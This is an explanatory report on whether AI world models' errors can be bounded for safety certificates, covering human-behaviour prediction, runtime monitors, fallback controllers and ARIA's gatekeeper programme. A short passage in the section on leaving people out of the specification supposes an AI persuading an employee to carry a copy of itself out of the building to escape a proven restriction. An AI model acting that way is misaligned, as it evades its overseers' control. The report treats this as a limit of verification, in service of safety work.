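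Measuring distance in a higher level's representation helped in the two navigation environments. But a more abstract representation is not always a safer measure of distance. In a task where a robot arm had to move a cube, using either of the two highest levels roughly halved the success rate of a one-level planner.

### Results of hierarchical planners

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a world model from Meta that planned for real robot arms in two laboratories. The arms picked up an object and put it somewhere else in 80% of trials with one kind of object and 65% with another. People supplied images of intermediate subgoals, and the arm worked towards the first for 4 time steps, the second for 10 and the last for 4.

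*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) replaced this help with a second, slower model that produces the subgoals. The resulting system, HWM, received only an image of the final state. With only that image, a planner using the fast model alone never succeeded at moving a cup or a box. The table compares single-level and hierarchical planning for HWM and for three-level versions of H-JEPA.

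| System | Task | One level | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HWM | Real arm, moving a cup | 0% | 70% |
| HWM | Real arm, moving a box | 0% | 60% |
| HWM | Push-T, goal 25 steps away | 84% | 89% |
| HWM | Push-T, goal 75 steps away | 17% | 61% |
| H-JEPA | Four-legged robot in a maze, about 82 steps | 18% | 73% |
| H-JEPA | Four rooms, 75 steps | 41% | 96% |
| H-JEPA | Simulated arm moving a cube, 20 steps | 32% | 60% |

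The gains on Push-T grew with the length of the task, which is consistent with LeCun's argument. The HWM experiments also tested his claim about long-term accuracy directly. To predict two seconds ahead, the fast model took up to 16 steps and the slow model took one. The fast model was more accurate up to about one second, and the slow one was more accurate beyond 1.5 seconds. This supports the claim, but over a much shorter time than a trip through a hospital takes.

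Adding levels did not always help. A fourth level lowered H-JEPA's average success on all three tasks in the table. On Push-T, H-JEPA did badly with three levels, probably because the recorded episodes were too short to provide enough training data. *FF-JEPA* (2026) reports encouraging but preliminary Push-T results for a hierarchical planner that needs no goal image. Li and colleagues' method made planning with H-JEPA models 9.6 to 18.8 times faster on long tasks, which could let a robot replan more often.

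These figures measure whether the system reached its goal, so a run could count as a success even if the robot passed too close to someone. HWM failed mainly because it misjudged things such as depth or made movements that narrowly missed. Its developers suspect that coarse subgoals lose details that the lower level needs for precise movements.

None of these systems appears to come with a bound on its abstraction error. Zhang and colleagues' theorem gives a lower bound on prediction error, but a certificate requires an upper bound.

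In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained world models with up to eight billion parameters on data from 12 kinds of robots. The average error fell along a smooth curve as they used more computing power for training, so they could predict the error of larger models from that of smaller ones. Models with lower error also planned better. The curve can help a developer decide how large a model to train, but it gives an average error in the units of the model's representation, not an upper limit in metres.

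## Modelling people

Engineers can measure how far the hospital robot rolls after it brakes, but they have no equation for a nurse's next step. To certify a bound on her position, a developer can try to predict what she will do and bound the prediction error. Or the developer can assume only a limit on what she can do, such as a maximum speed, and make the plan safe for every movement within that limit. A bound on prediction error is useful only if people are fairly predictable, and how predictable they are depends greatly on what the developer is trying to predict.

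### Predicting lives and choices

The Fragile Families Challenge tested predictions of life outcomes from data collected several years earlier. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe how 160 teams of researchers used data on 4,242 families who had a child in a large American city around 2000. The data ran from the child's birth to age nine and included 12,942 variables for each family, drawn from interviews, tests and home visits. The teams predicted six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the family faced eviction. They could train their models on the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers scored the entries on outcomes withheld from the teams.

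An entry scored 0 if it was no more accurate than guessing the average for everyone, and 1 if it was perfect. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The score uses squared errors, so at 0.2 the typical (root-mean-square) error was only about 11% smaller than from guessing the average, and at 0.05 it was less than 3% smaller. A simple regression with four variables did almost as well as the best entries.

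The entries were also closer to one another than the best one was to the truth, so the spread of the 160 predictions would have been far too small as an error margin. For eviction, layoffs and job training, the errors were large for the families that experienced the event. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, 6% of families in the training data faced eviction and 21% had a layoff, which makes the scores for the two outcomes hard to compare.

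Salganik and colleagues stress that predictability may differ for other outcomes, data and groups of people. Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, told Princeton SPIA (2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories lack important variables. For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the same long-running study to look for the causes of this unpredictability. Other kinds of data may help. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models using essays predicted these outcomes about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessment did. But its sample was born in Britain in 1958, so the result may not hold for other people.

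The robot needs predictions for the next few seconds, not the next six years. Centaur, a model of human choices in psychology experiments, is closer to this task. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. Their dataset contains more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. They further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest.

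Centaur gave new participants' choices an average probability of about 64% (a geometric mean, converted from the log-likelihoods Binz and colleagues reported), compared with about 57% for specialised psychological models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. Centaur also did well in some unfamiliar experiments. In a game with three options, which no game in its training data had, it gave people's choices a probability of about 66%, compared with 38% for a specialised model. On logical reasoning problems, a field also left out of the training data, Centaur's figure was 19% and Llama's was 15%.

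Centaur also played a game by itself, with its own choices fed back in, as a world model feeds each prediction into the next. Its average score was 54.1, close to the human average of 52.8. This shows that Centaur can imitate a group of players, but a guardrail needs a prediction of what one particular nurse might do. If her choice is partly random, even a perfect model can give only the probability of each option.

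*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because Centaur proposes no mechanism for how people think. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a test comparing only outputs could give the same score to a system that thinks and one that doesn't. These criticisms matter more for psychology than for the robot, which only needs to predict where the nurse will go. Still, like the network that predicted orbits without learning Newton's law, Centaur may fail outside the kinds of experiments it was tested on.

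### When people react to the model

A model of people can also become inaccurate because people react to the system that uses it, so that the system itself causes a distribution shift. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, so a good safety record from the first year might not apply to the second. Similarly, hospital staff may keep clear of the robot at first, then learn that it always stops and begin to step out in front of it.

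Economists know a version of this problem as the Lucas critique, after a 1976 paper by Robert Lucas. For example, past data may show that unemployment is low when inflation is high. If a central bank raises inflation to create jobs, firms and workers come to expect it and change their prices and wage demands, so the old relationship can disappear. Lucas concluded that relationships estimated under one policy are a poor guide to what will happen under another.

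A world model takes the robot's next action as an input, so it can represent how a nurse reacts to that action. But she also reacts to how she has seen the robot behave over several months. If the developer installs a bolder planner, the robot's behaviour changes, and records of her past reactions may no longer be a good guide to how she will behave.

In 2020, Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues formalized this problem as performative prediction. In their framework, the data come from a distribution *D*(*f*) that depends on which predictor *f* is in use, rather than from one fixed distribution as in ordinary machine learning. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) describes deploying a predictor as an intervention that can change the outcome, much as a medical treatment does.

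Write *L*(*h*, *D*(*f*)) for the average error of a predictor *h* on the data that arise when people use *f*. A predictor *f* is performatively stable if, for every alternative *h*,

*L*(*f*, *D*(*f*)) ≤ *L*(*h*, *D*(*f*)).

So if the developer looks only at data collected while *f* was in use, no alternative seems better. A predictor is performatively optimal if

*L*(*f*, *D*(*f*)) ≤ *L*(*h*, *D*(*h*)),

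where each alternative is judged on the data it would itself produce.

Suppose the robot has a screen that shows the probability that an oncoming nurse will pass on the robot's left. She passes on the left if the number is above 50%, passes on the right if it is below 50%, and chooses at random if it is exactly 50%. A predictor that always shows 50% is then perfectly calibrated and stable but gives the robot no information about which side she will take, whereas one that always shows 100% is right every time.

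*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a predictor can pass every calibration test in a very wide class and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. A model of people certified on its calibration record may therefore be useless for choosing a path.

### Public forecasts that come true

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people's reactions to a public forecast can make it false. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that this does not have to happen. Let *P* be the published forecast and *R*(*P*) the outcome that follows once people have reacted to it. The forecast comes true if

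*P* = *R*(*P*).

Such a fixed point always exists if *R* is continuous and its values stay within the range of possible forecasts. At the lowest possible forecast, the outcome can't be lower than the forecast, and at the highest, it can't be higher. Because *R* is continuous, the two must be equal somewhere in that range.

Suppose the hospital posts a forecast of how many people will use the corridor at noon, and some staff avoid the corridor if the number is high. If *R*(*P*) = 60 − 0.5*P* is the number who use it when the forecast is *P*, then 60 people use it after a forecast of 0, 30 after a forecast of 60, and exactly 40 after a forecast of 40.

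Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know *R*, including how much people believe the forecast. But trial and error can sometimes replace this knowledge. If the hospital starts with a forecast of 0 and then posts each day's count as the next day's forecast, the counts are 60, 30, 45, about 38 and about 41, eventually settling at 40. If every extra person in the forecast kept one and a half people away, the counts would instead swing more and more widely.

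A fixed point may also fail to exist. Suppose 50 people come when the forecast is 30 or less, and only 10 come when it is higher. Then no single-number forecast is correct. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a related problem in a more general model of an economy. Even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

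Perdomo avoids the need for continuity by letting the forecaster choose at random and requiring forecasts to match outcomes only on average. If the hospital posts 30 on about half the days and 31 on the rest, the average forecast and the average count are both about 30, but each day's forecast is wrong by about 20 people. The method therefore does not give the robot a limit on how many people it will meet.

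Perdomo's stronger guarantees cover many such tests at once, such as whether forecasts for night shifts match outcomes on average. For 1,000 tests, 95% confidence and outcomes between 0 and 1, one term in his error bound is about 0.003 after a million observations. Reducing that term to 0.00001 takes about 100 billion observations. The result counters Morgenstern's claim that accurate social forecasts are impossible, but it doesn't guarantee the small worst-case error that a guardrail needs.

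*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) argues that institutions should respond to these effects with continuous engagement instead of searching for an equilibrium. The hospital would watch how staff behave around the robot and revise its model when their behaviour changes. That seems sensible, but a certificate based on last year's behaviour would need to be revised just as regularly.

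### Limiting what people are assumed able to do

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and easy to interpret, and add that such a model would amount to an artificial general intelligence. They propose instead to model each person nondeterministically, so that a plan has to be safe for every behaviour the model allows.

This also helps with performative effects. If the bound assumes only that the nurse moves no faster than 2.5 m per second, it holds as long as she stays within that speed, even if she changes her behaviour because she trusts the robot or has learned that it always stops.

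The drawback is a very large set of possible positions. Moving at up to 2.5 m per second in any direction, she could be anywhere within 5 m after two seconds. In a corridor 2.4 m wide, this covers the full width along a stretch of nearly 10 m. After the ten seconds of a twenty-step plan, she could be up to 25 m away. The robot may therefore have to stop.

Stopping doesn't satisfy the original specification either, because the nurse can walk up to a stationary robot. The hospital could instead require the robot to be stationary whenever anyone is within 0.5 m. Suppose the robot is travelling at 1 m per second, takes half a second to react and then brakes on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.3. It travels about 0.67 m before stopping, which takes about 0.84 seconds. In that time, the nurse can walk 2.1 m towards it. The robot must therefore begin to stop when she is about 3.3 m away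 (0.5 + 0.67 + 2.1).

At 0.3 m per second, the distance is still about 2.2 m, because most of it comes from the nurse's speed and the robot's reaction time. The robot cannot stay that far from her while passing in this corridor, so it has to wait until she has gone by. The plan is safe under these assumptions, but in a busy corridor the robot may never deliver the medicines.

### The freezing-robot problem

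In a dense crowd, a planner may classify every path as unsafe and stop the robot, or make it swerve unnecessarily. Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the freezing-robot problem in 2010. One cause is overcautious prediction. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) describes how the combined predictions for many people can cover all the space the robot could move into.

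Predicting each person's path more accurately does not always help a robot navigate. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where everyone would walk if it weren't there. If three people walking side by side fill a corridor, an accurate prediction of their paths leaves no gap for the robot. People usually make room for each other, so a planner that models this cooperation can find a path through the gap they are likely to open.

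Trautman tested the idea in 488 runs in a dining hall at Caltech. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, his best cooperative planner did about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Later work has reduced freezing in other ways. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where pedestrians could trap the robot and steers it around that area, which cut the rate of freezing by more than 80% in difficult scenarios.

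These results support modelling cooperation but don't certify it. A planner that assumes people will make room excludes from its set the cases where they don't, such as a visitor looking at a phone. Trautman and Patel (2020), in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, found that one version of Trautman's planner had no collisions in a crowd simulator but was unsafe in 17% of tests on recordings of real pedestrians. They attribute the difference to simulated people giving way too readily. People in a recording can't react to the robot, so these tests may be too harsh, but the gap is large enough to rule out using the simulator's result as a bound.

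### Assuming reasonable conduct

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driving technology company, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which makes the assumptions about other people's conduct explicit. Under RSS, a self-driving car has to be safe for anything other road users might reasonably do, but not for everything they are physically able to do.

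The rule for following another car shows how this works. Suppose the rear car travels at speed *v* and the front car at speed *u*. The rear car takes a time *r* to respond and may accelerate at up to *a* meanwhile. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most *c*. The rear car must keep a distance of at least

*vr* + ½*ar*² + (*v* + *ar*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*c*),

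or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while braking.

If both cars travel at 20 m per second, with *r* = 1 second, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *c* = 8 m per second squared, the required distance is 56.5 m. If the front car might stop instantly, the last term disappears and the distance grows to 81.5 m. Assuming a limit on how hard the front car can brake therefore shortens the required distance by 25 m, but someone has to justify that limit. It fails, for example, if the front car hits a wall.

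Engineers can prove safety under such assumptions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) represents the cars' permitted choices with a nondeterministic model and proves that cars following RSS do not collide in the direction of travel. According to *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), the RSS rules would lead to zero accidents if every car followed them. The paper also describes RSS's line between assertive and aggressive driving as social, because the line depends on what a society accepts.

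The hospital could adopt a similar rule for its corridor. Suppose the robot is 0.6 m wide and drives 0.1 m from one wall, and everyone it meets stays in the other half of the corridor. Ignoring small steering errors, the gap between the robot and a person is always at least 0.5 m, so the robot can pass without stopping. This gap follows from the widths if people stay in their half, but no theorem can establish that they will.

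If one person in 10,000 steps across the middle as the robot passes, and the robot meets 200 people a day, this happens about once every 50 days. To certify a rate of one in 100,000 by testing, the hospital would again need about 300,000 meetings in which nobody does this. It would also have to show that people won't behave differently as they get used to the robot. After an accident, RSS can establish who broke the rules, but a patient with dementia who wanders into the robot's path may be hurt even though the robot followed every rule.

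One solution is to use a narrow set of behaviours for the full specification and a wide set for the most serious harms. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly suggest that self-driving cars meet a full specification in listed scenarios and a smaller core specification outside them. The robot could keep 0.5 m from people who stay in their half, while the low top speed and soft bumper from the earlier example limit the force of a collision with anyone who does not. The hospital can then certify the limit on serious injury without assuming that people stay in their half.

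### When the AI acts by speaking

A nondeterministic model works in the corridor because physical limits rule out most of what might happen in the next second. No comparable limit applies to how people respond to words. After reading a chatbot's answer about a painkiller, a patient may follow the advice, ignore it, take ten times the dose or pass it on to a friend. If the model has to include everything people are able to do, its set of possible outcomes contains all of these responses for every answer the chatbot could give.

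The verifier then cannot distinguish a good answer from a bad one. "Take one tablet" fails because the patient might take ten, and "ask your doctor" fails for the same reason. Giving no answer also fails, because the patient may already have the tablets. A guardrail that uses this set must either block every answer or rely on a specification too weak to protect anyone.

To separate good answers from bad ones, the model still has to predict how people respond to particular words. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a robust rule against harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts in complicated ways. They consider requiring instead that the AI never give advice it believes to be harmful. But checking this would require a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs, and people also disagree about what counts as harm.

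A developer can more easily check the text itself. For example, a program can block every answer that recommends more than a fixed dose of a listed drug, without any model of the patient. This is a useful certificate for one kind of mistake, but it does not cover an answer that talks a patient out of seeing a doctor. An AI that searches for persuasive answers may also find other harmful ones that the rule allows.

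### Leaving people out of the specification

Joar Skalse, joint lead author of the 2024 paper, accepts that some world models may have to include human behaviour, but thinks it is probably better to leave it out where possible. Whether it can be left out depends on the safety specification. He gives the examples of an AI never copying itself to an outside computer, never communicating outside a trusted channel and never tampering with a particular sensor. To check these, a verifier needs a model of the computers, networks and sensors, which people have designed and can describe much more precisely than they can describe a nurse's behaviour.

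Dalrymple and colleagues list similar goals, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or AI hardware that works only in a certain place or for a limited time. They also describe an AI that translates software from one programming language to another. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to be free of certain security faults. The world model consists of the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do, so it can leave out how the program's users behave.

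Specifications like these avoid much of the difficulty of modelling people, and they are probably the best place to look for strong guarantees about general-purpose AI. But they limit only what the machine does. An AI that has been proven unable to copy itself over a network could still persuade an employee to carry a copy out of the building. If the AI can talk to people, the developer has to extend the specification to their actions, restrict what the AI can say to them, or accept that the certificate does not cover what it persuades them to do.

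## Limiting where the model is used and detecting when it fails

When no error bound covers the open world, a developer can certify the model for a limited operating domain. A hospital, for example, can list the conditions in which its robot may drive, although nobody can list in advance every conversation a chatbot will have. The system then has to check during use that it is still inside the domain and switch to a safe action when it is not. The guarantee depends on this check and the safe action as well as on the model.

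### The fallback, step by step

For the robot, the procedure could have six steps.

1. The hospital certifies the model's error for the main corridor by day, with at most ten people present, nobody moving faster than 3 m per second, and a tyre friction coefficient of at least 0.3.
2. Engineers choose a sensor and a threshold for each condition. The threshold leaves some room, so the robot might give up at eight people because two more could arrive while it brakes.
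3. Every half-second, the monitor compares the sensor readings with the thresholds.
4. The planner proposes an action, and the verifier checks that the robot could still brake safely after carrying it out.
5. If either check fails or takes too long, the robot brakes.
6. It stays where it is until the conditions hold again or a member of staff takes over.

The braking check comes from the black-box simplex architecture, which Dalrymple describes in his 2024 thesis for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. The planner can be any network, because before any proposal takes effect, the verifier must confirm that a backup controller could very probably still bring the system to a safe state afterwards. The proof works by induction. The robot starts at rest, which is safe. Each approved action leaves it able to brake safely, so if the next check fails, it can still use the braking manoeuvre that the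 previous check approved.

Engineers need to replace "very probably" with a number. If the robot falls back 20 times a day and braking fails once in 100,000 attempts, the hospital can expect about one failure every 14 years. But the robot falls back mostly in difficult situations, so engineers have to establish that failure rate for those situations, not for braking in general.

This design can also shift the need for a certificate from the large world model to a much smaller one. If the robot only has to be stationary whenever anyone is within 0.5 m, the verifier can check each action with a small model of brakes and walking speeds. Errors in the large model may make the robot choose a slow route or stop needlessly, but it cannot break the rule as long as the small model is right. The hospital needs a bound on the large model only if the robot will rely on its predictions, for example to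 pass close to a nurse because the model predicts that she will keep to her side.

### What the fallback takes for granted

The design also requires that the robot can observe the edge of its operating domain, that the monitor detects in time when the robot is about to leave it, and that a safe action is always available.

| Condition | How the robot checks it | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
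| Main corridor | Its position on a map | The map is out of date |
| Daytime | A clock | Hardly ever |
| At most ten people | A count from the scanner | Some people are behind a bed |
| Nobody faster than 3 m per second | Speeds from the scanner | Someone runs out of a side door |
| Friction of at least 0.3 | Wheel slip during braking | The robot has not braked yet |

A monitor can also share the faults of the model it checks. Wang and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a robot approaching an obstacle it cannot see. If the robot's internal state loses the obstacle's location, the model may predict a clear path, and a delay in acting may then leave too little time to stop. A monitor that uses the same internal state would miss the error, so a monitor needs another source of information.

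If the monitor takes half a second to respond, the robot needs the same 0.67 m as before to stop from 1 m per second. How much time it has to stop depends on the kind of edge. The end of the corridor is easy to handle because the map shows it long before the robot gets there. A visitor who runs out of a side door 2 m away at 4 m per second reaches the robot in half a second, possibly before the monitor's next reading.

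A more sensitive monitor detects failures earlier but causes more false alarms. If it stops the robot by mistake in 0.1% of half-second steps, and these mistakes are independent, a trip of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of at least one needless stop. Staff may then be tempted to switch the monitor off.

A slow robot can usually stop safely, unless it would block a fire exit. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a grid operator cannot make a city safe by cutting off its power. Such systems need a backup that can keep operating them, such as a simpler controller. In its April 2025 call for proposals, ARIA asked for a backup policy that would satisfy the safety specification in a wider variety of situations, even if it performed worse at the task. Someone must still prove that the backup works in the situations that trigger the switch to it, which are often outside the domain where the main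 model has a certificate.

### Recognising unfamiliar situations

A developer might hope to avoid listing conditions by using out-of-distribution detection, which means training a network to recognise any situation unlike its training data.

In some cases, detecting an unfamiliar situation is impossible. If a thin film of water looks exactly like polish to the robot's camera, no detector can tell them apart from the image. A detector can also fail when the images differ slightly. It learns mainly from familiar examples, because nobody can collect examples of everything else, and it has to accept images close to them or it would reject new images of the ordinary corridor. Some dangerous situation may produce images within the range it accepts. More pictures of the ordinary corridor do not show where that range should end unless we assume something about how unfamiliar images differ from familiar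 ones.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) use the standard theory of learning from examples to study whether out-of-distribution detection can be learned. They find a necessary condition for detection to be learnable and use it to prove that detection is not learnable in several scenarios. They also note that some assumptions behind these proofs may not hold in practice, and they give theoretical support for some existing detection methods.

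In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) consider the existing theory too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability from a weaker, non-uniform kind, and show that several negative results become positive under the weaker one. In learning theory, "uniform" generally means that one number of examples is enough for every case, while "non-uniform" allows the number to depend on the case. The positive results help researchers who want to know whether detection can work at all. They are less useful for a certificate, because a developer who does not know which case applies may not know when the detector has seen enough examples.

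Monitoring a certified system is easier than detecting unfamiliar inputs in general, because the monitor only has to check the assumptions in the proof. A nurse in fancy dress may look unlike anyone in the training data, but her costume doesn't affect a proof that assumes only a top speed for people. A wet floor may invalidate a proof even though it looks familiar. Dalrymple's thesis proposes monitoring whether incoming data fit the mathematical model, and especially whether they fit the claims that a safety proof makes about the environment. This works for every assumption that a sensor can measure, but not for assumptions that nobody wrote down.

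### Margins that follow recent errors

Another type of monitor measures the model's errors during use and widens the safety margin when they grow. The usual method is adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published in 2021. Ordinary conformal prediction calculates a fixed margin from calibration cases, while the adaptive version keeps changing the miss rate it uses to calculate the margin.

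Let α be the share of predictions that may miss in the long run, and α*ₜ* the setting in use at step *t*. A miss is an error larger than the margin. After each step, the software updates the setting by

α*ₜ*₊₁ = α*ₜ* + λ(α − miss*ₜ*),

where miss*ₜ* is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and λ controls how fast the setting changes. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers the setting by 0.04, which widens the margin. A correct prediction raises it by 0.01, so four correct predictions cancel one miss.

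If the setting falls below 0, the margin becomes infinite and the misses stop. If it rises above 1, the margin becomes so small that every prediction counts as a miss. The setting therefore always stays between −λ and 1 + λ. Adding up the updates shows that after *T* steps, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + λ)/(λ*T*).

With the values above and a starting setting of 0.2, this is 17/*T*, or 1.7 percentage points after 1,000 steps. The result needs no assumption about the data, so it holds even when conditions change without warning.

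The guarantee is much less useful for very rare errors. If α is 0.00001, a single miss cancels the effect of 99,999 correct predictions. After an early miss with λ = 0.05, the setting drops to about −0.05 and takes about 100,000 steps to get back to zero. The margin is infinite until then, so the method meets its target by not relying on the model, and the robot would stand still for almost 14 hours.

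*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses the method in a safety filter called ACoFi. A safety filter lets one controller carry out the task and replaces its actions when they look dangerous. In ACoFi, a network gives each proposed action a safety value, which is high if the system should be able to avoid failure afterwards. One step later, the filter recalculates the value from the new observation, records how much too high the first value was, and uses these records to set the adaptive margin. If the next action's value does not exceed the margin plus a fixed reserve, a second learned controller takes over and tries only to stay safe.

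In tests on a simulated car avoiding two obstacles and on another simulated driving task, ACoFi led to fewer safety violations than a filter with a fixed threshold, especially in conditions unlike the training data. Under its theorem, in the long run, at most a share α of the task controller's actions lead to a learned safety value below the chosen limit. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. It limits errors as measured by the network's own values, not collisions, and it does not certify the second controller. They argue that a low value does not make failure inevitable, because the values are only approximate and the system may still recover. They add that each early violation makes the filter more cautious.

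### The first serious error

Becoming more cautious after an error doesn't help if the error has already hurt someone. Suppose the robot has driven on dry floors all morning, and its margin has shrunk. It begins to brake 20 cm before the point where it has to stop. It would need 17 cm on a dry floor, but this floor is wet, with a friction coefficient of 0.1, so it needs 51 cm. After half a second, the monitor detects that the robot is still moving at about 0.5 m per second, although the model predicted a standstill. By then the robot has travelled 38 cm, which puts it 18 cm past the point where it had to stop. The fallback is to brake, which doesn't help because the robot is already braking as hard as it can.

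The long-run guarantee still holds, because it allows occasional misses and doesn't limit how serious they are. ACoFi also has no history at its first step, so Huriot and colleagues advise starting with an action known to be safe.

The hospital could prevent this accident in two ways, but only if someone has thought of wet floors. The robot could brake gently whenever it enters a new stretch of floor, as drivers sometimes do on ice, to check the friction before it depends on its brakes. Or it could always assume a friction coefficient of 0.1, which requires 34 cm of extra clearance.

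### Comparing the prediction with the next observation

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, argue that ACoFi monitors the wrong quantity. Its safety values come from a network trained on the world model's predictions, so if the world model is wrong, the values can be consistent with one another and still be wrong about the world. Cao and Bansal instead measure the world model's error directly. At each step, their filter compares the state that the model predicted with the state inferred from the new observation. It uses adaptive conformal inference to turn the recent differences into a radius. It then searches the states within that radius of the next predicted state for the lowest safety value and uses it to judge the action.

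Cao and Bansal tested their filter on a simulated car that entered a slippery zone and moved 1.5 times as fast as its model predicted. The model had been trained on 1,500 runs without such a zone. ACoFi's measure of error stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered, and the car crashed. UNISafe, a filter that acts more cautiously when the predictions of several networks differ, also failed because the networks all made the same wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal's filter detected the error immediately and steered the car away. It had time to do so because the error appeared before the car reached the obstacle.

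Cao and Bansal tested their filter and three others on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. They replayed 20 successful and 20 failed recordings with each filter in each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. In ordinary conditions, all the filters prevented many of the failures. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, only their filter and UNISafe prevented most of them. When the model received images about two-thirds of a second old, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the next best. Their filter took about 40 of the 67 milliseconds available for each step, roughly twice as long as the others.

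Caution can also leave tasks unfinished. In a simulated task where an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase, UNISafe had the fewest failures under altered conditions, but it often stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter had the highest success rate there, although it too left more runs unfinished than before the conditions were altered.

These are good results for a monitor, but they are not a certificate. Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the error exceeds the radius. With their settings for the tomato task, there is at least a 75% chance that the error exceeds the radius in no more than a fraction 0.45 + 17/*T* of *T* steps. Over ten seconds, or 150 steps, that limit is about 56%. The theorem also assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, which may fail once the filter starts to intervene. They acknowledge that the method is reactive and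 gives no formal safety guarantee.

The radius also has an upper limit, set from calibration runs, so that the search does not consider physically meaningless states. The filter therefore cannot fully account for an error much larger than those in calibration. It also compares only what the model represents, so if the model omits a parked trolley, the predicted and inferred states can match perfectly while the robot drives into the trolley.

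A developer could instead try to predict where a model will fail. Cao and Bansal cite Hansen and Wang's *Hallucination in World Models Is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) among recent work on limiting such errors. A reliable warning before the first error would solve the timing problem, but a certificate would also need a bound on how often errors occur without a warning.

### ARIA's gatekeeper programme

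ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to build guarantees of this kind for real systems. Dalrymple's thesis describes a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within agreed safety limits. Human experts and AI assistants would write a mathematical model of the system's surroundings. An AI would then search for a checkable proof that, from every plausible starting condition, the chance of an unsafe outcome stays below a set limit. In one example, the chance that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must be below 1 in 10,000.

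Dalrymple wanted the programme to start with a demonstration in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid, rather than try to cover the open world straight away. He looked for applications that scientists already understood in principle and could measure well enough, and where small differences in starting conditions would not make the predictions unreliable. These criteria exclude many of the situations where a world model's error is hard to bound.

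ARIA divided the work into mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine British teams received grants for the first phase of applications. One Oxford team planned to use probabilistic models and an established verification tool to analyse AI that manages business processes. Another, SAGEflex, planned to help AI systems coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the grid. Its researchers said the lack of safety guarantees had kept power companies from adopting such systems.

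For machine learning, ARIA planned to give a single £18 million award to a non-profit organisation. It offered to fund up to five teams for three and a half months while they prepared proposals, and warned that it might choose none of them.

### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area in November 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says every leading AI model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. By then he thought that AI would soon gain many of the abilities the programme needed without a dedicated team, and that ARIA would probably have selected no one for the award.

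ARIA later dropped the second phase of applications in physical systems, again because AI had advanced faster than it had expected. The applications were meant to show a safer way to deploy AI than general chat access. ARIA wrote that events had disproved its hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. Under the earlier plan, it would have chosen two to four fields in July 2026, and teams would have delivered products or real pilot schemes by the end of 2027.

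Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, adds a political reason in the May 2026 thesis. The original programme aimed to build an international consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. Ammann writes that timely consensus has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. The £18 million went to the mathematical tools.

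These reasons concern the pace of AI and the prospects for agreement, so the cancellations are not evidence that nobody can bound a world model's error. But the programme has given up, at least for now, the trials that were most likely to show whether its method works on a physical system.

ARIA let the first-phase projects run to completion and considered extending a few of them. It has described the progress of one team, SAILS, which studies medicine supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified the most promising uses. The team is working with companies to build and test AI systems. This is useful preparation, but ARIA's account doesn't include a figure for how closely the models match real supply chains.

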